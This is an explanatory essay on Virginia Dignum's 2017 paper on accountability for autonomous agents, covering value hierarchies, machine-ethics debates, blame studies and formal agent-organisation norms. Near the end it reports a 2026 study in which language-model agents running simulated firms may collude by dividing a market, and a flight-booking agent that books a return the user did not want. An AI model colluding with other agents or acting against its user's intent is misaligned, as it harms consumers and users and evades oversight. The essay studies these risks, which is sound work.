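# Virginia Dignum's "Responsible Autonomy" (2017) and accountability for what autonomous agents decide

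## What the paper argues

In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum argues that designers should build autonomous agents so that others can trace a decision to stated values and to the people and organisations behind the system. An autonomous agent is software or a robot that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction from a person, such as a self-driving car or a hospital robot that decides which patient to visit next. When an agent does harm, the person nearest to it may have given no order that led to the harm, so anyone seeking an explanation has to look to the owner, the manufacturer, the programmers or the rules under which the agent ran.

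Dignum came to the subject from studying groups of agents. She took a PhD at Utrecht University in 2004 after more than 12 years in consultancy and system development, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Virginia Dignum*. Her thesis was on agent organisations, systems in which designers specify the roles, goals and rules separately from the agents that fill the roles. By 2017 she was at Delft University of Technology and executive director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, which announced the paper in *Responsible Autonomy in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). She is now professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden and directs the AI Policy Lab, according to the university's page *Virginia Dignum*.

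*Responsible Autonomy* appeared in the "AI and autonomy" track of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Melbourne in August 2017. It is on pages 4698 to 4704 of the proceedings. Autonomy was a special theme that year. In the call for papers, IJCAI cited autonomous cars, drones and personal assistants, and asked among other things whether norms (explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions) could be a basis for managing autonomous machines. The organisers allowed six pages of text and one of references, which partly explains why the paper treats most of its topics briefly.

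### The argument and the ART principles

Dignum argues that learning and adaptation now let AI systems act without direct human control, and that in a changing environment nobody can always steer or predict the consequences. She also holds that these systems are artefacts, fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users. Her response to this tension is that the chain of responsibility is getting longer, and that people need definitions of control and responsibility that still work as it lengthens.

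Her next premise, that design is never free of values, comes from value-sensitive design, an approach that takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, use "value" for whatever a person or group considers important in life. In one of their examples, a video link between colleagues can show each office blurred, which protects privacy, or sharp, which lets the group see who is in and what they are doing. An engineer who picks the resolution has settled a question of values, perhaps without noticing. In a clearer case from their study of web browsers, the browsers of 1999, like those of 1995, accepted every cookie by default without notifying new users.

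Nobody can check or contest a value that is left implicit in a default setting. Dignum gives this point less argument than it deserves, mostly saying that explicit values lead to better understanding and trust, but her practical demands depend on it. She says designers should elicit the values of everyone with a stake in the system, write them down in order of priority, and link them to what the system does.

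She condenses these demands into three principles, accountability, responsibility and transparency, or ART. In the introduction they read as specifications for a system:

- Accountability for a decision must be derivable from the algorithms and data that the system used. The system therefore needs a representation of the moral values and social norms that hold where it operates.
- Responsibility requires a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and everyone else whose actions contributed, even where the machine was the direct cause.
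- Transparency means that people can inspect the algorithms and the data, including where the data came from and how they change.

Dignum defines her terms more precisely later in the paper, when she compares four options for where a decision is made: by a person, through regulated surroundings, by the machine, or by chance. Accountability now covers answerability, blameworthiness and liability. Responsibility means being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure. Transparency means that data, processes and results are open to inspection and monitoring.

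The two versions of accountability differ because a complete log of a decision is evidence but doesn't settle who is to blame or liable. An engineer could record every step a car took before a collision and still leave open who pays. Responsibility is defined as being in charge or being the cause, and these can also separate, as when a car causes a collision while its owner is in charge of it. Dignum thinks accountability and responsibility usually go together, but that a learning algorithm can be responsible, as the cause, without being able to answer for what it did. Her example of the reverse is chief executives who have said they were accountable for a company's decisions but not responsible for fraud inside it.

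### From values to requirements

Dignum links values to behaviour using the value hierarchy of the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Van de Poel's *Design for values* (2024) puts values at the top, norms below them, and design requirements at the bottom. Norms spell out what respecting a value means in a particular context, and design requirements are concrete enough to build to. One of his examples, reported by the Delft Design for Values Institute in *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), is a hen house. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

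The links work in both directions. If someone asks why the floor must be that large, the designer can answer that the figure exists for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare. If someone asks whether the hen house respects animal welfare, the designer can answer that meeting the figure "counts as" giving enough space, which in turn counts as serving welfare. "Counts as" comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose formula is "X counts as Y in context C".

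The "counts as" claim is the riskier of the two. A builder can sincerely add a feature for the sake of welfare, and the feature can still fall far short of securing it. At the lecture that the Delft Design for Values Institute reported on, someone asked whether a designer who cares about hens should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said his approach did not cover it.

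Dignum and three colleagues developed the idea further in *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019). The paper swaps the labels, using "counts as" for the step down from value to requirement and "for the sake of" for the step up, but the individual statements stay the same. One example is a system that advises on mortgages. From the customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy. The requirement is then that no other personal data enter the system, and an auditor can check that from the inputs, without opening up the software.

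In an invented example, not taken from any of these papers, a robot looks after a man at home after a stroke. It reminds him to take his pills, measures his blood pressure and watches for falls. The value is privacy, and after talking to patients and nurses, the designers settle on the norm that health information goes only to the people who treat him. This norm leads to two requirements. The robot must send its readings only to the district nurse, and it must erase camera images after a day unless it has detected a fall.

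When the man's daughter asks for the readings, the robot withholds them. If the hierarchy is on file, she can trace the refusal to the rule, the rule to the norm, and the norm to privacy, and see where to object. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy: secrecy, control over one's own information, and contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only where it is appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer. The robot's designers chose something like contextual integrity. If they had chosen control, the norm would have been that the patient decides, and the robot would have needed a setting he could change. Withholding the readings from his daughter would then violate his privacy if he wanted her to have them.

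So the word at the top of the hierarchy can stay the same while the behaviour at the bottom reverses. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) recommends the hierarchy for this reason, to structure a focused debate among people who disagree about what a value requires, though the hierarchy does not determine whose interpretation should prevail.

### Moral theories, value priorities and the trolley

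A machine that weighs values for itself also needs a way to reason about them, and Dignum takes three candidates from moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Deontologists judge it by whether it complies with a duty or moral rule. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do in the circumstances.

Dignum's test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot move, and an observer can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. She treats this as an abstraction of practical dilemmas, such as those of a medicine dispenser with too little of a drug for two patients or a rescue robot that must decide whom to reach first. In her view, these dilemmas have no optimal solution, and the answer depends on which ethical theory the agent follows and which values it ranks highest.

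Dignum takes the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise, and reports evidence from samples in 67 nations for how these values relate to one another. People differ in how they rank them. He arranges the values along two axes: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Conservation includes security, conformity and tradition.

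If conservation comes first, a consequentialist agent in Dignum's account pulls the lever to save the largest number of lives. A deontological agent consults traffic law, and possibly higher law such as human rights. A virtuous agent takes no action, because a virtuous person does not deliberately do harm.

This is a thin demonstration. The deontological answer names the rules the agent would look up but gives no verdict, although elsewhere in the paper an agent following a human-rights approach leaves the lever alone because nobody may decide over the lives of others. It is also hard to see what giving conservation priority adds for the consequentialist, who saves the most lives in the paper even when no value has priority. The ranking of values shows mainly in the deontologist's respect for existing law. Doing nothing may also be a risky policy for a machine. Dignum cites an experiment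 by Bertram Malle in which people blamed robots less than humans for acting and more for failing to act.

The ranking of values matters more in Dignum's other example, a self-driving car that must endanger either its passenger or pedestrians. She writes that the car will more likely protect the passenger if hedonism comes first, and may protect the pedestrians if benevolence does. The general point is sound, but the labels fit Schwartz's definitions poorly. Schwartz defines hedonism as pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself, and places safety under security. He defines benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent personal contact, which describes family in the car better than strangers on the crossing. Concern for strangers falls under universalism. A programmer who implemented "benevolence" from Schwartz's definition could therefore produce a car that does the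 opposite of what Dignum expected. This supports her advice to write down how the values are interpreted.

### What people accept and what is acceptable

Somebody has to choose the ranking, since it can decide who gets hurt. Dignum allows for asking the public, through crowdsourcing or direct democracy, but warns that a community may accept something morally unacceptable or reject something morally fine. She recalls the emperor at the circus who interprets the bidding of the crowd.

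The survey evidence Dignum cites gives another reason for care in building "what people accept" into a car, because people may judge one design more moral but prefer to buy another. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies with American participants. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy it. The median was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. The participants were not necessarily representative of the United States, and few of them can have faced such a purchase.

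Dignum's proposed check on public opinion is weaker than her warning. She suggests measuring moral acceptability with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as harm, fairness and authority. She had tried this with Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues in *MOOD*, a paper about an online debating platform. They defined social acceptance as a collective decision on individual preferences and measured it by a vote. To measure moral acceptability, they gave the platform's users reworded items from the questionnaire, but they did not test whether the new wording was valid. A deeper difficulty is that a questionnaire also collects opinions. It can separate a person's moral judgement from their preference, but if a whole community has a bad moral judgement, the questionnaire will record that judgement. Van de Poel instead distinguishes what people happen to value from what they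 have reason to value. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He would have stakeholders test their stated values in collective deliberation. Dignum suggests combining ethical theory with the values a community holds, but gives no rule for when they conflict.

Dignum calls the paper a "sketch of the possibilities", and it contains no implementation and no experiment of her own. Her discussion of engineering mainly covers what each ethical theory would require of a program. A consequentialist agent must reason about the effects of its actions, a deontological agent about the actions themselves and their relation to institutional norms, and a virtuous agent about its own motives, with some way to represent regret. All of this is hard to do in real time. The effects of an action have no natural limit in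 space or time, so somebody must decide how far ahead the machine looks before it acts. The problem remains with rules, because a designer can typically find out whether two duties conflict only by tracing their effects.

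## Who should make the decision: a person, an institution or the machine

If a machine cannot trace the effects of an action in the time it has, its designers may want someone else to make the decision. Dignum points out that most work on machine ethics assumes the machine decides, although in practice machines often decide very little by themselves. She compares four mechanisms: human control, regulation of the environment, an artificial moral agent (AMA) and random choice. An AMA reasons about right and wrong when it decides and can explain its decisions in those terms.

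Dignum matches the mechanisms to three levels of system, drawing on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008). A tool, such as a search engine, has no autonomy or social awareness, and its only morality is what its engineers built in. An assistant acts independently in open environments but follows hard-wired ethical rules. A partner can reflect on its behaviour, argue about it and adjust it to the people it works with. The table shows where Dignum places accountability, responsibility and transparency in each case. Her own table leaves out random choice, which she covers in the text.

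| Mechanism | Level of system | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Tool | User | User | User |
| Regulation | Assistant | Institution | Institution | System, by requirement |
| AMA | Partner | System, by explanation | System, by deliberation | System, by requirement |
| Random choice | Any | Not possible | Not possible | Not discussed |

Random choice is meant to let a machine facing two wrongs avoid deliberately choosing either. This has some appeal when a medicine dispenser has one dose and two patients with equal claims, since a lottery favours neither. But the designer who decided to install the lottery still seems responsible for the result, and Dignum's chain of responsibility would lead back to that designer.

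### A person

Human control ranges from an autopilot, where the system is in control and a person supervises, to what Dignum calls a "guardian angel", where the person acts and the system supervises. In either case, the system must work in real time, keep the user aware of the situation, and show its internal state in a form the user can understand. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) gives the example of Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech. The operator sees the estimate and decides what to do.

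The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues on principle for keeping people in charge. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her view, robots should remain in the service of people, and designers should deliberately avoid making them moral agents. Because people will own the robots, people are responsible for the robots' existence and abilities. On this view, a manufacturer that lets a car "decide" whom to endanger has made that choice itself and cannot pass responsibility to the car. A person or company also has something to lose, and so has a reason to take care.

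Dignum cites Bryson and her co-author Philip Kime as placing all responsibility with the developer, whereas the argument above rests on ownership. A hospital robot's owner and developer are usually different organisations, so agreeing that "people" are responsible would not settle a dispute between them.

Bryson's argument is about who is responsible for a decision, and it doesn't require a person to make each one. A hospital can be responsible for a robot that works alone at night. Human control requires more, because somebody has to be able to step in. A driver who has watched an autopilot for hours may have only seconds to understand what is happening. It also seems wrong to leave all three principles to the user, because users cannot inspect the manufacturer's algorithms, and under Dignum's own technical requirements the system must explain itself to them.

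### An institution

Dignum's example of regulation is the smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. The designers arrange the surroundings so that a vehicle never faces a moral dilemma and needs little moral reasoning of its own. This requires a formal link from values to norms to behaviour, and institutions that monitor and control the system. The moral reasoning can happen offline, before any car is on the road.

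A road authority has a real advantage over a car because it can spend a year on a question that the car would have to settle in half a second. It can consult the people affected, publish the rule, apply it to every make of car and change it if it works badly. Societies already handle many dangerous machines this way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the guards on lawn mowers, the sensors in lift doors and the practice of not using chainsaws in daycare centres. Even an unpredictable program can be harmless in a restricted setting. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but it could only make moves in a game of Go.

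Regulation, however, depends on closing off the environment. Fences can keep pedestrians off a motorway, but not off a residential street where a child may run after a ball. Yet Dignum assigns regulation to assistants, which she defines as acting in open environments. She also describes regulation as making deviation impossible, which would leave the monitoring institutions with little to do. It would be more realistic to assume that agents can break the rules and to have somebody monitor them for violations.

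### The machine

The case for artificial moral agents (AMAs) starts from situations that nobody foresaw. Engineers cannot write rules for these situations, and there may be no supervisor to ask when one arises. The machine will do something anyway, so it should take account of what is at stake. Wallach and Allen have argued that systems will increasingly need "ethical subroutines" of their own as they become more sophisticated and work in more varied settings.

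In *No Pizza for You*, a paper that Dignum co-wrote for the same 2017 conference, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues show how an agent could do this. Their robot chooses a meal for an elderly person. It is a BDI agent (for belief, desire and intention), a program that pursues its goals by selecting from a library of plans. The robot has four values to serve: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Each value has a target and a current state, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The programmers annotate the plans with numbers for how far they raise or lower each state. The robot then looks for the plan that minimises the sum, over the four values, of

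salience × (target − state)²

Salience is how much the value matters for the current goal. The state is the one expected after the meal, and a value at or above its target adds nothing. The formula squares each shortfall, so the most neglected values dominate. A shortfall of 60 counts four times as much as one of 30.

In the main example, all four values are equally salient and each has a target of 100. Desire is at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The choices are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local shop, or pizza from an "evil" multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable. Eating either pizza reduces health by five points, but walking to the local shop restores four. The figures for local pizza are averages because the trip is on foot in good weather and by car in bad. The last column applies the formula to the printed numbers, and the option with the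 lowest total should be chosen.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

Cranefield and colleagues report that the program chose local pizza in about 0.23 seconds, but by the printed numbers it should have chosen the frozen meal. The states may be printed in the wrong order, since local pizza does rank first with desire at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50. Anyone with the paper can find the discrepancy because it gives the values and the arithmetic, but the person eating the pizza could not.

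The program's choice depends on the priority given to each of the four values. It picks the frozen meal when all four are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else. If wealth is somewhat more important than the rest and sustainability doesn't matter, it picks the evil pizza. The paper attributes this to the cost saving, which explains why the evil pizza beats local pizza but not why it beats the frozen meal, which is even cheaper and also healthier. The only reason to prefer the evil pizza to the frozen meal is that the user wants pizza, so an explanation that names one value can leave out the one that settled the choice.

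This is one invented scenario. The model also avoids some of the hardest cases, because its designers stipulate that two conflicting values cannot both be important at the same time. They left scalability and the use of values to explain behaviour for future work. *Why Bad Coffee* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and Dignum, 2022) later presented and evaluated an algorithm that generates explanations for agents of this type.

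### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Dignum is inconsistent about whether an artificial moral agent (AMA) is accountable. She remarks that an algorithm can be responsible but not accountable, yet her table lists the AMA as accountable "by explanation". She puts chief executives in the reverse position, accountable but not responsible, and cites an interview with Ken Lay, the former head of Enron.

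The contradiction disappears if the remark applies only to machine-learning algorithms that cannot explain their decisions, since an AMA can by definition explain its own. But this reading makes accountability depend on explanation alone, and Dignum's definition also includes blameworthiness and liability.

Suppose the meal robot serves pizza to a man with diabetes and he ends up in hospital. The robot can report that his desire was far below its target and that eating pizza lowers health by only five points. This explanation is useful because it shows his family that somebody entered −5 for a meal that was dangerous to him, and they can ask who. But the robot did not choose that figure, and it cannot pay the hospital or lose its licence, so the family would still want an answer from the care company. Lay, by contrast, denied responsibility for the fraud, but a court could still try him.

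People need explanations, like logs, as evidence to hold someone accountable. Dignum soon moved partly toward this view. In *Ethics by Design* (2018), she, Baldoni and colleagues define accountability as a system's need to explain and justify its decisions, but they also write that accountability "must remain on the humans" who designed, deployed or used the machine. They observe that people rarely have to explain how they reached a decision, and that when they do, the purpose is to assign liability. A machine should explain its decisions routinely, and its explanations can help its makers improve it, which is a good reason to build explanation into a machine even if the machine can never be liable.

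### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that nobody has given a good enough reason to build artificial moral agents (AMAs), and they call for a moratorium on selling them. Their best argument is that something can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. A heart monitor in intensive care doesn't need to either. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, the product should be called a safe robot, because calling it moral encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

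They also find the usual arguments for giving robots moral reasoning hard to combine. Some advocates say robots need it because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, and others say it will make the public trust them. But if robots need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable, it is odd to offer that reasoning as grounds for trusting them. A machine's consistency is also not much of a benefit unless somebody already knows the right answers. Even if machines reasoned better than people, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them.

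One of their own examples shows the limits of this argument. An elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. They use the example to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do, but a robot without moral reasoning will also either bring the wine or not, and its default setting determines which. Their position is still defensible if the man and his carers can agree on a rule in advance. It is weaker for requests that nobody thought to discuss.

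Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Each author considers the criticised reasons in turn. They don't share all of these reasons, but they agree that the scientific study of AMAs has considerable value. This doesn't answer the call for a moratorium, which covers only commercial products and is meant to give academics time for that study. Part of the dispute is over what counts as an AMA. Under the reply's definition, a machine designed to avoid unethical consequences is an AMA even if it does no ethical reasoning, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call it a safe robot.

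### Whom people blame

People may also judge the same act differently depending on who performs it. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), which Dignum cites, reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. A runaway mine train will kill the four miners aboard unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot is at the switch. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train, and blamed it more if it did not. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought diverting it was permissible.

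Later studies have supported the finding about blame better than the one about expectations. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, found the same pattern of blame in three further studies. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States put more blame on robots that fail to intervene. By 2025 Malle's group had results from thirteen studies. According to Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, these results show that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less for inaction.

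These studies share authors, so outside evidence is useful. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that people blamed humans and machines equally for violating norms. In their third study, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other. If that happens outside the laboratory, a company could benefit from presenting its robot as the one that decided, which is a practical argument for Bryson's position.

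Chen and Xie reused the mine-train story with 1,002 American adults in August 2025. They asked what was permissible and what the agent should do, but did not measure blame. The same share of respondents, 71.1%, thought it permissible for the repairman to divert the train as for the robot. When asked what the agent should do, 78.7% said the robot should divert the train and 73.1% said the repairman should, a difference that could be due to chance. The share for the robot fell to 68.3% when the story added that company engineers had programmed the robot. When the question was what the engineers should program the robot to do, 65.3% said it should be programmed to divert the train. Both shares were below the repairman's 73.1%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

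Mentioning the engineers thus seems to make people less willing to accept the sacrifice. One explanation Chen and Xie suggest is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. They did not tell participants whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People may judge a trained robot's makers less strictly, since it may follow a policy that no engineer chose.

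## How agent organisations tie an agent's actions to roles and rules

Dignum had studied institutions longer than the other decision-makers she compares. In her doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), she set out OperA, a model for specifying an organisation without knowing which agents will join it. Agents in an open system come from different makers and pursue their own goals, so whoever runs an online market or a conference cannot inspect or reprogram them. In *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations* (2004), Dignum, Dignum and Meyer saw a similar problem in companies, where people get work done in ways that official procedures don't describe. They expected software that fits real practice to succeed far more often than software that follows the official workflow.

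### OperA: roles and contracts

OperA therefore describes the organisation's aims separately from the agents. The owners' wishes go into an organisational model with four structures:

- The social structure lists the roles, their objectives and how they depend on one another.
- The interaction structure sets out the scenes in which roles meet, such as the reviewing of a paper, and the order of those scenes. It fixes the results to reach and leaves most of the steps to the agents.
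- The normative structure holds the norms for roles and scenes.
- The communicative structure defines the vocabulary and the kinds of message.

An agent joins an organisation by accepting a role under a social contract, which Dignum and colleagues compare to a labour contract. The agent commits to the role's goals and rules, and the organisation may punish it for breaking them. Because agents can negotiate their terms, one organisational model can run with many populations of agents. Agents also make contracts with each other about how they will carry out a particular scene.

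Dependencies between roles matter when an agent cannot do its job alone. Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, imagine fans fighting after a match between Feyenoord and Ajax. Medics have to reach the injured, but fans of one side block the way to the other side's casualties, and the medics cannot move them by force. In the specification, the medic role depends on the police role to clear the way. A medic can therefore work out whom to ask, and the police officer can work out whom to tell once the way is clear.

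OperA's designers expect some agents to break their contracts. Each agent is responsible for keeping to its contracts, perhaps with the help of a monitoring agent, and the organisation is responsible for checking that it does. The designer can enforce contracts only through norms, rules and sanctions.

### The late review

OMNI, which combines OperA with the HarmonIA model, adds a path from an organisation's values down to rules that a program can check. Dignum, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum illustrate this in *A Model of Almost Everything* with a foundation that runs a research conference. Under its statutes, the foundation is a non-profit body that promotes science. The designers extract values from the statutes. One is the sharing of information, which they write as D(share(info)), with D for "desires". A value doesn't specify what anyone must do, so they translate it into a norm that obliges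 the foundation to disseminate research.

Further down are the roles. A member of the programme committee has the objective of getting papers reviewed, and has access to the conference software. The member must understand English, review assigned papers on time, and refuse papers by direct colleagues. In OMNI's notation, the norm about deadlines is:

`done(assign_paper(P, me, Deadline)) → O_PCmember(review_paper(P, Rep) < do(pass(Deadline)))`

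The formula is written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. P is the paper, "me" is the agent in the role, and Rep is the review. "Done" means an action has taken place, and the arrow means "if … then". O means obligation, and its subscript shows which role has the obligation. The sign < means "before", and do(pass(Deadline)) is the passing of the deadline, which the notation treats as an action. So if someone has assigned the member a paper, the member must review it before the deadline passes.

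A program cannot observe an obligation, only what agents do. The designers therefore convert the norm into a rule that contains no "ought":

`done(assign_paper(P, me, Deadline)) ∧ ¬done(review_paper(P, Rep)) → [pass(Deadline)] V4`

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The square brackets mean that once the action inside them has happened, what follows is always true. V4 labels a violation. If the member has been given a paper and has not reviewed it, V4 holds as soon as the deadline passes.

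The entry for V4 also specifies a sanction (deleting the member from the committee list) and a repair (finding a new reviewer and setting a new deadline). The roles responsible for detecting the violation are the organiser and the session chair.

Suppose a member receives a paper in March, with the review due on 1 April, and submits nothing. On 2 April the organiser registers V4, removes the member and reassigns the paper. An author who asks why the paper was reassigned can trace the removal to the rule, the rule to the norm, and the norm towards the foundation's values. The social contract shows which agent had taken the role and on what terms, which may include reviewing fewer papers than usual.

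The record thus shows that, within the organisation, the agent that held the role is accountable for the late review. It also suggests who is accountable if nobody notices the delay, because detecting it was somebody's job. It does not explain the delay, since the organisation's own agents can see only what other agents do, not what they believe or intend. The contract also does not have to name the agent's owner or developer. If the reviewer were a program, someone would have to add those names to get the chain of responsibility that Dignum asked for in 2017.

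The printed rules also contain a mistake. A member who receives a colleague's paper must refuse it by the next day. But a refused paper still counts as assigned and unreviewed, so V4 applies when the deadline passes, and the organiser expels a member who obeyed the rules. Adding one condition would fix this. The mistake is easy to find because the rules are written down, but it also shows how much an author of explicit norms has to foresee, even for a task as orderly as reviewing papers.

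Delegation makes it harder to say who answers. Dignum and Dignum (2007), in *A Logic for Agent Organizations*, offer a definition of responsibility that allows for it. Without its operator for time, it reads:

`R_a φ ≡ H_a φ ∨ H_a R_b φ`

R_a φ means that agent a is responsible for the result φ, H_a means that a attempts something, ≡ means "is equivalent to" and ∨ means "or". So a is responsible for a result if it attempts to bring the result about or attempts to make another agent, b, responsible for it. Because b can delegate in turn, the definition allows a chain of delegation. Taken strictly, though, it rules out negligence, because an agent that neither tries nor delegates is not responsible and so has no responsibility to neglect. The reviewer's norm avoids this problem because the obligation begins with the assignment, whatever the reviewer then does.

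### The connection to the 2017 paper

*Responsible Autonomy* cites neither OperA nor OMNI. It cites two methods for linking values to formal requirements, van de Poel's value hierarchy and "Making Norms Concrete", a 2010 paper by Huib Aldewereld and three colleagues. Two of those colleagues, Frank Dignum and Javier Vázquez-Salceda, are among OMNI's three authors. Virginia Dignum also cites earlier work on norms when she places most "normative systems" at the level of assistants, which she matches with regulation.

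The ideas overlap too. OMNI has both the formal link from values to behaviour and the monitoring institutions that Dignum requires for regulation. It also uses "counts as" the way the value hierarchy does, so holding the 2004 conference counts as organising a conference, which counts as disseminating knowledge. In the 2007 logic, "responsible for" means "in charge of", much as it does in the 2017 paper. One can reasonably infer that the institutional answer grew out of this research, but Dignum doesn't say so. However, regulation in the 2017 paper is meant to rule out deviation, while OMNI is designed for outside agents that will sometimes deviate and gives somebody the job of catching them.

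### Judging a system from the outside

An organisation may be unable to see inside its member agents, just as a bank may be unable to see inside its neural network. The 2019 Glass-Box proposal, by Aler Tubella and colleagues, including both Dignums, applies the same approach to opaque systems. Its first stage is interpretation. In the mortgage example, the designers consider privacy and fairness, and identify three kinds of fairness: between bank and customer, between customers, and over time. They then attach norms to each kind. One norm is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Another is that two customers should get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes are within $100 of each other and their loans are within $5,000. Finally, the designers turn the norms into requirements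 on the system's inputs and outputs.

In the second stage, observation, an auditor uses monitoring, simulation or formal proof to check the software's inputs and outputs against the requirements. Because the auditor doesn't need to examine the software's internal workings, the same test works for a neural network and a set of hand-written rules, and a regulator could compare the two.

This is weaker than the transparency Dignum wanted in 2017, but it is more realistic for neural networks. Aler Tubella and colleagues write that they can guarantee adherence to a value if the system stays inside the box. The guarantee is only as good as their interpretation of the value. A bank could approve everyone below the 30% line, treat people above it arbitrarily, and still pass that test. The norm on similar customers would catch some of this, but applicants aged 39 and 40 might fall into different brackets,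 and then nobody would compare them. A pass also does not show why the system refused anyone.

The authors acknowledge that it is hard to decide how strict the box's limits should be. A cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate becomes unworkable when that rate falls to zero, and a cap at the central bank's rate plus two may be too loose to ensure much fairness. Comparing each decision with every earlier one would be slow. The authors had not yet implemented their approach, and they add that without laws to assign responsibility, such tools could leave the same gap in accountability as a private militia.

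### Agents built on language models

Virginia and Frank Dignum returned to older research on multi-agent systems when companies began to sell "agentic AI", meaning systems in which a language model plans and acts through software tools. In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), they list ten ideas from that research and assess how far the new agents use them. They rate norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled". They argue that because developers assume a model has absorbed social rules from its training data, nobody can identify the rule an agent followed or the duties of its role.

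Dignum and Dignum illustrate the problem of predictability with an agent that books a user's flights to a conference. The first time, it books an outward flight that arrives just before the first session and a return just after the last. The next time, it books a return on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. A better prompt would have prevented this, but users forget things. Dignum and Dignum think a wrong action can be worse than none, because other agents may build on it, and the user may discover the error only after a hotel and several meetings depend on it. They suggest starting with a traditional agent that has explicit goals and checks results, and letting a language model handle the practical details. Here, the check could be a simple rule that the return flight must leave after the last session.

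However, they do not want norms to work as fixed constraints. In their example, nobody blames a driver for speeding to a maternity ward with a partner in labour. In their view, a norm's importance becomes clear when people decide to violate it, and a personal assistant should understand when to obey an order and when to question it. They doubt that models can learn this from data, because violations are rare and take many forms.

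This is a good point, but it also counts against the older systems. OMNI lets an agent break a norm, but the entry for V4 has no place for an excuse, so a reviewer who spent March in hospital still loses the committee seat. Someone would have to write that exception in advance. A language model might recognise a good excuse better than a list of exceptions would. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explores part of this possibility and notes that earlier approaches require people to encode norms in logic by hand. In its text-based test, five models answered questions about 30 short stories involving five norms. Dignum and Dignum give examples, such as ChatGPT declining to joke about fat people but joking about tall ones, but no measurements.

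### Adding the institution

Their claim describes what language-model agents lack by default, and in 2026 several researchers tried to supply it. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation by its roles, the model that fills each role, a coordination method, and a label marking each role as responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. When the organisation loads, the software checks that at most one role is accountable. This check prevents two agents from each leaving a matter to the other, but it would still accept an organisation in which no role is accountable.

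A more direct test concerns collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents which behave well alone can drift into harmful arrangements when they interact, so safety has to come partly from the rules around them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulated market, in a companion paper with the same main title. They place their work in the tradition of norms and electronic institutions, and cite OMNI.

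Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can see past prices, quantities and profits. They can collude by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product. The researchers compared the firms' specialisation and market shares with what independent competition would produce, and graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

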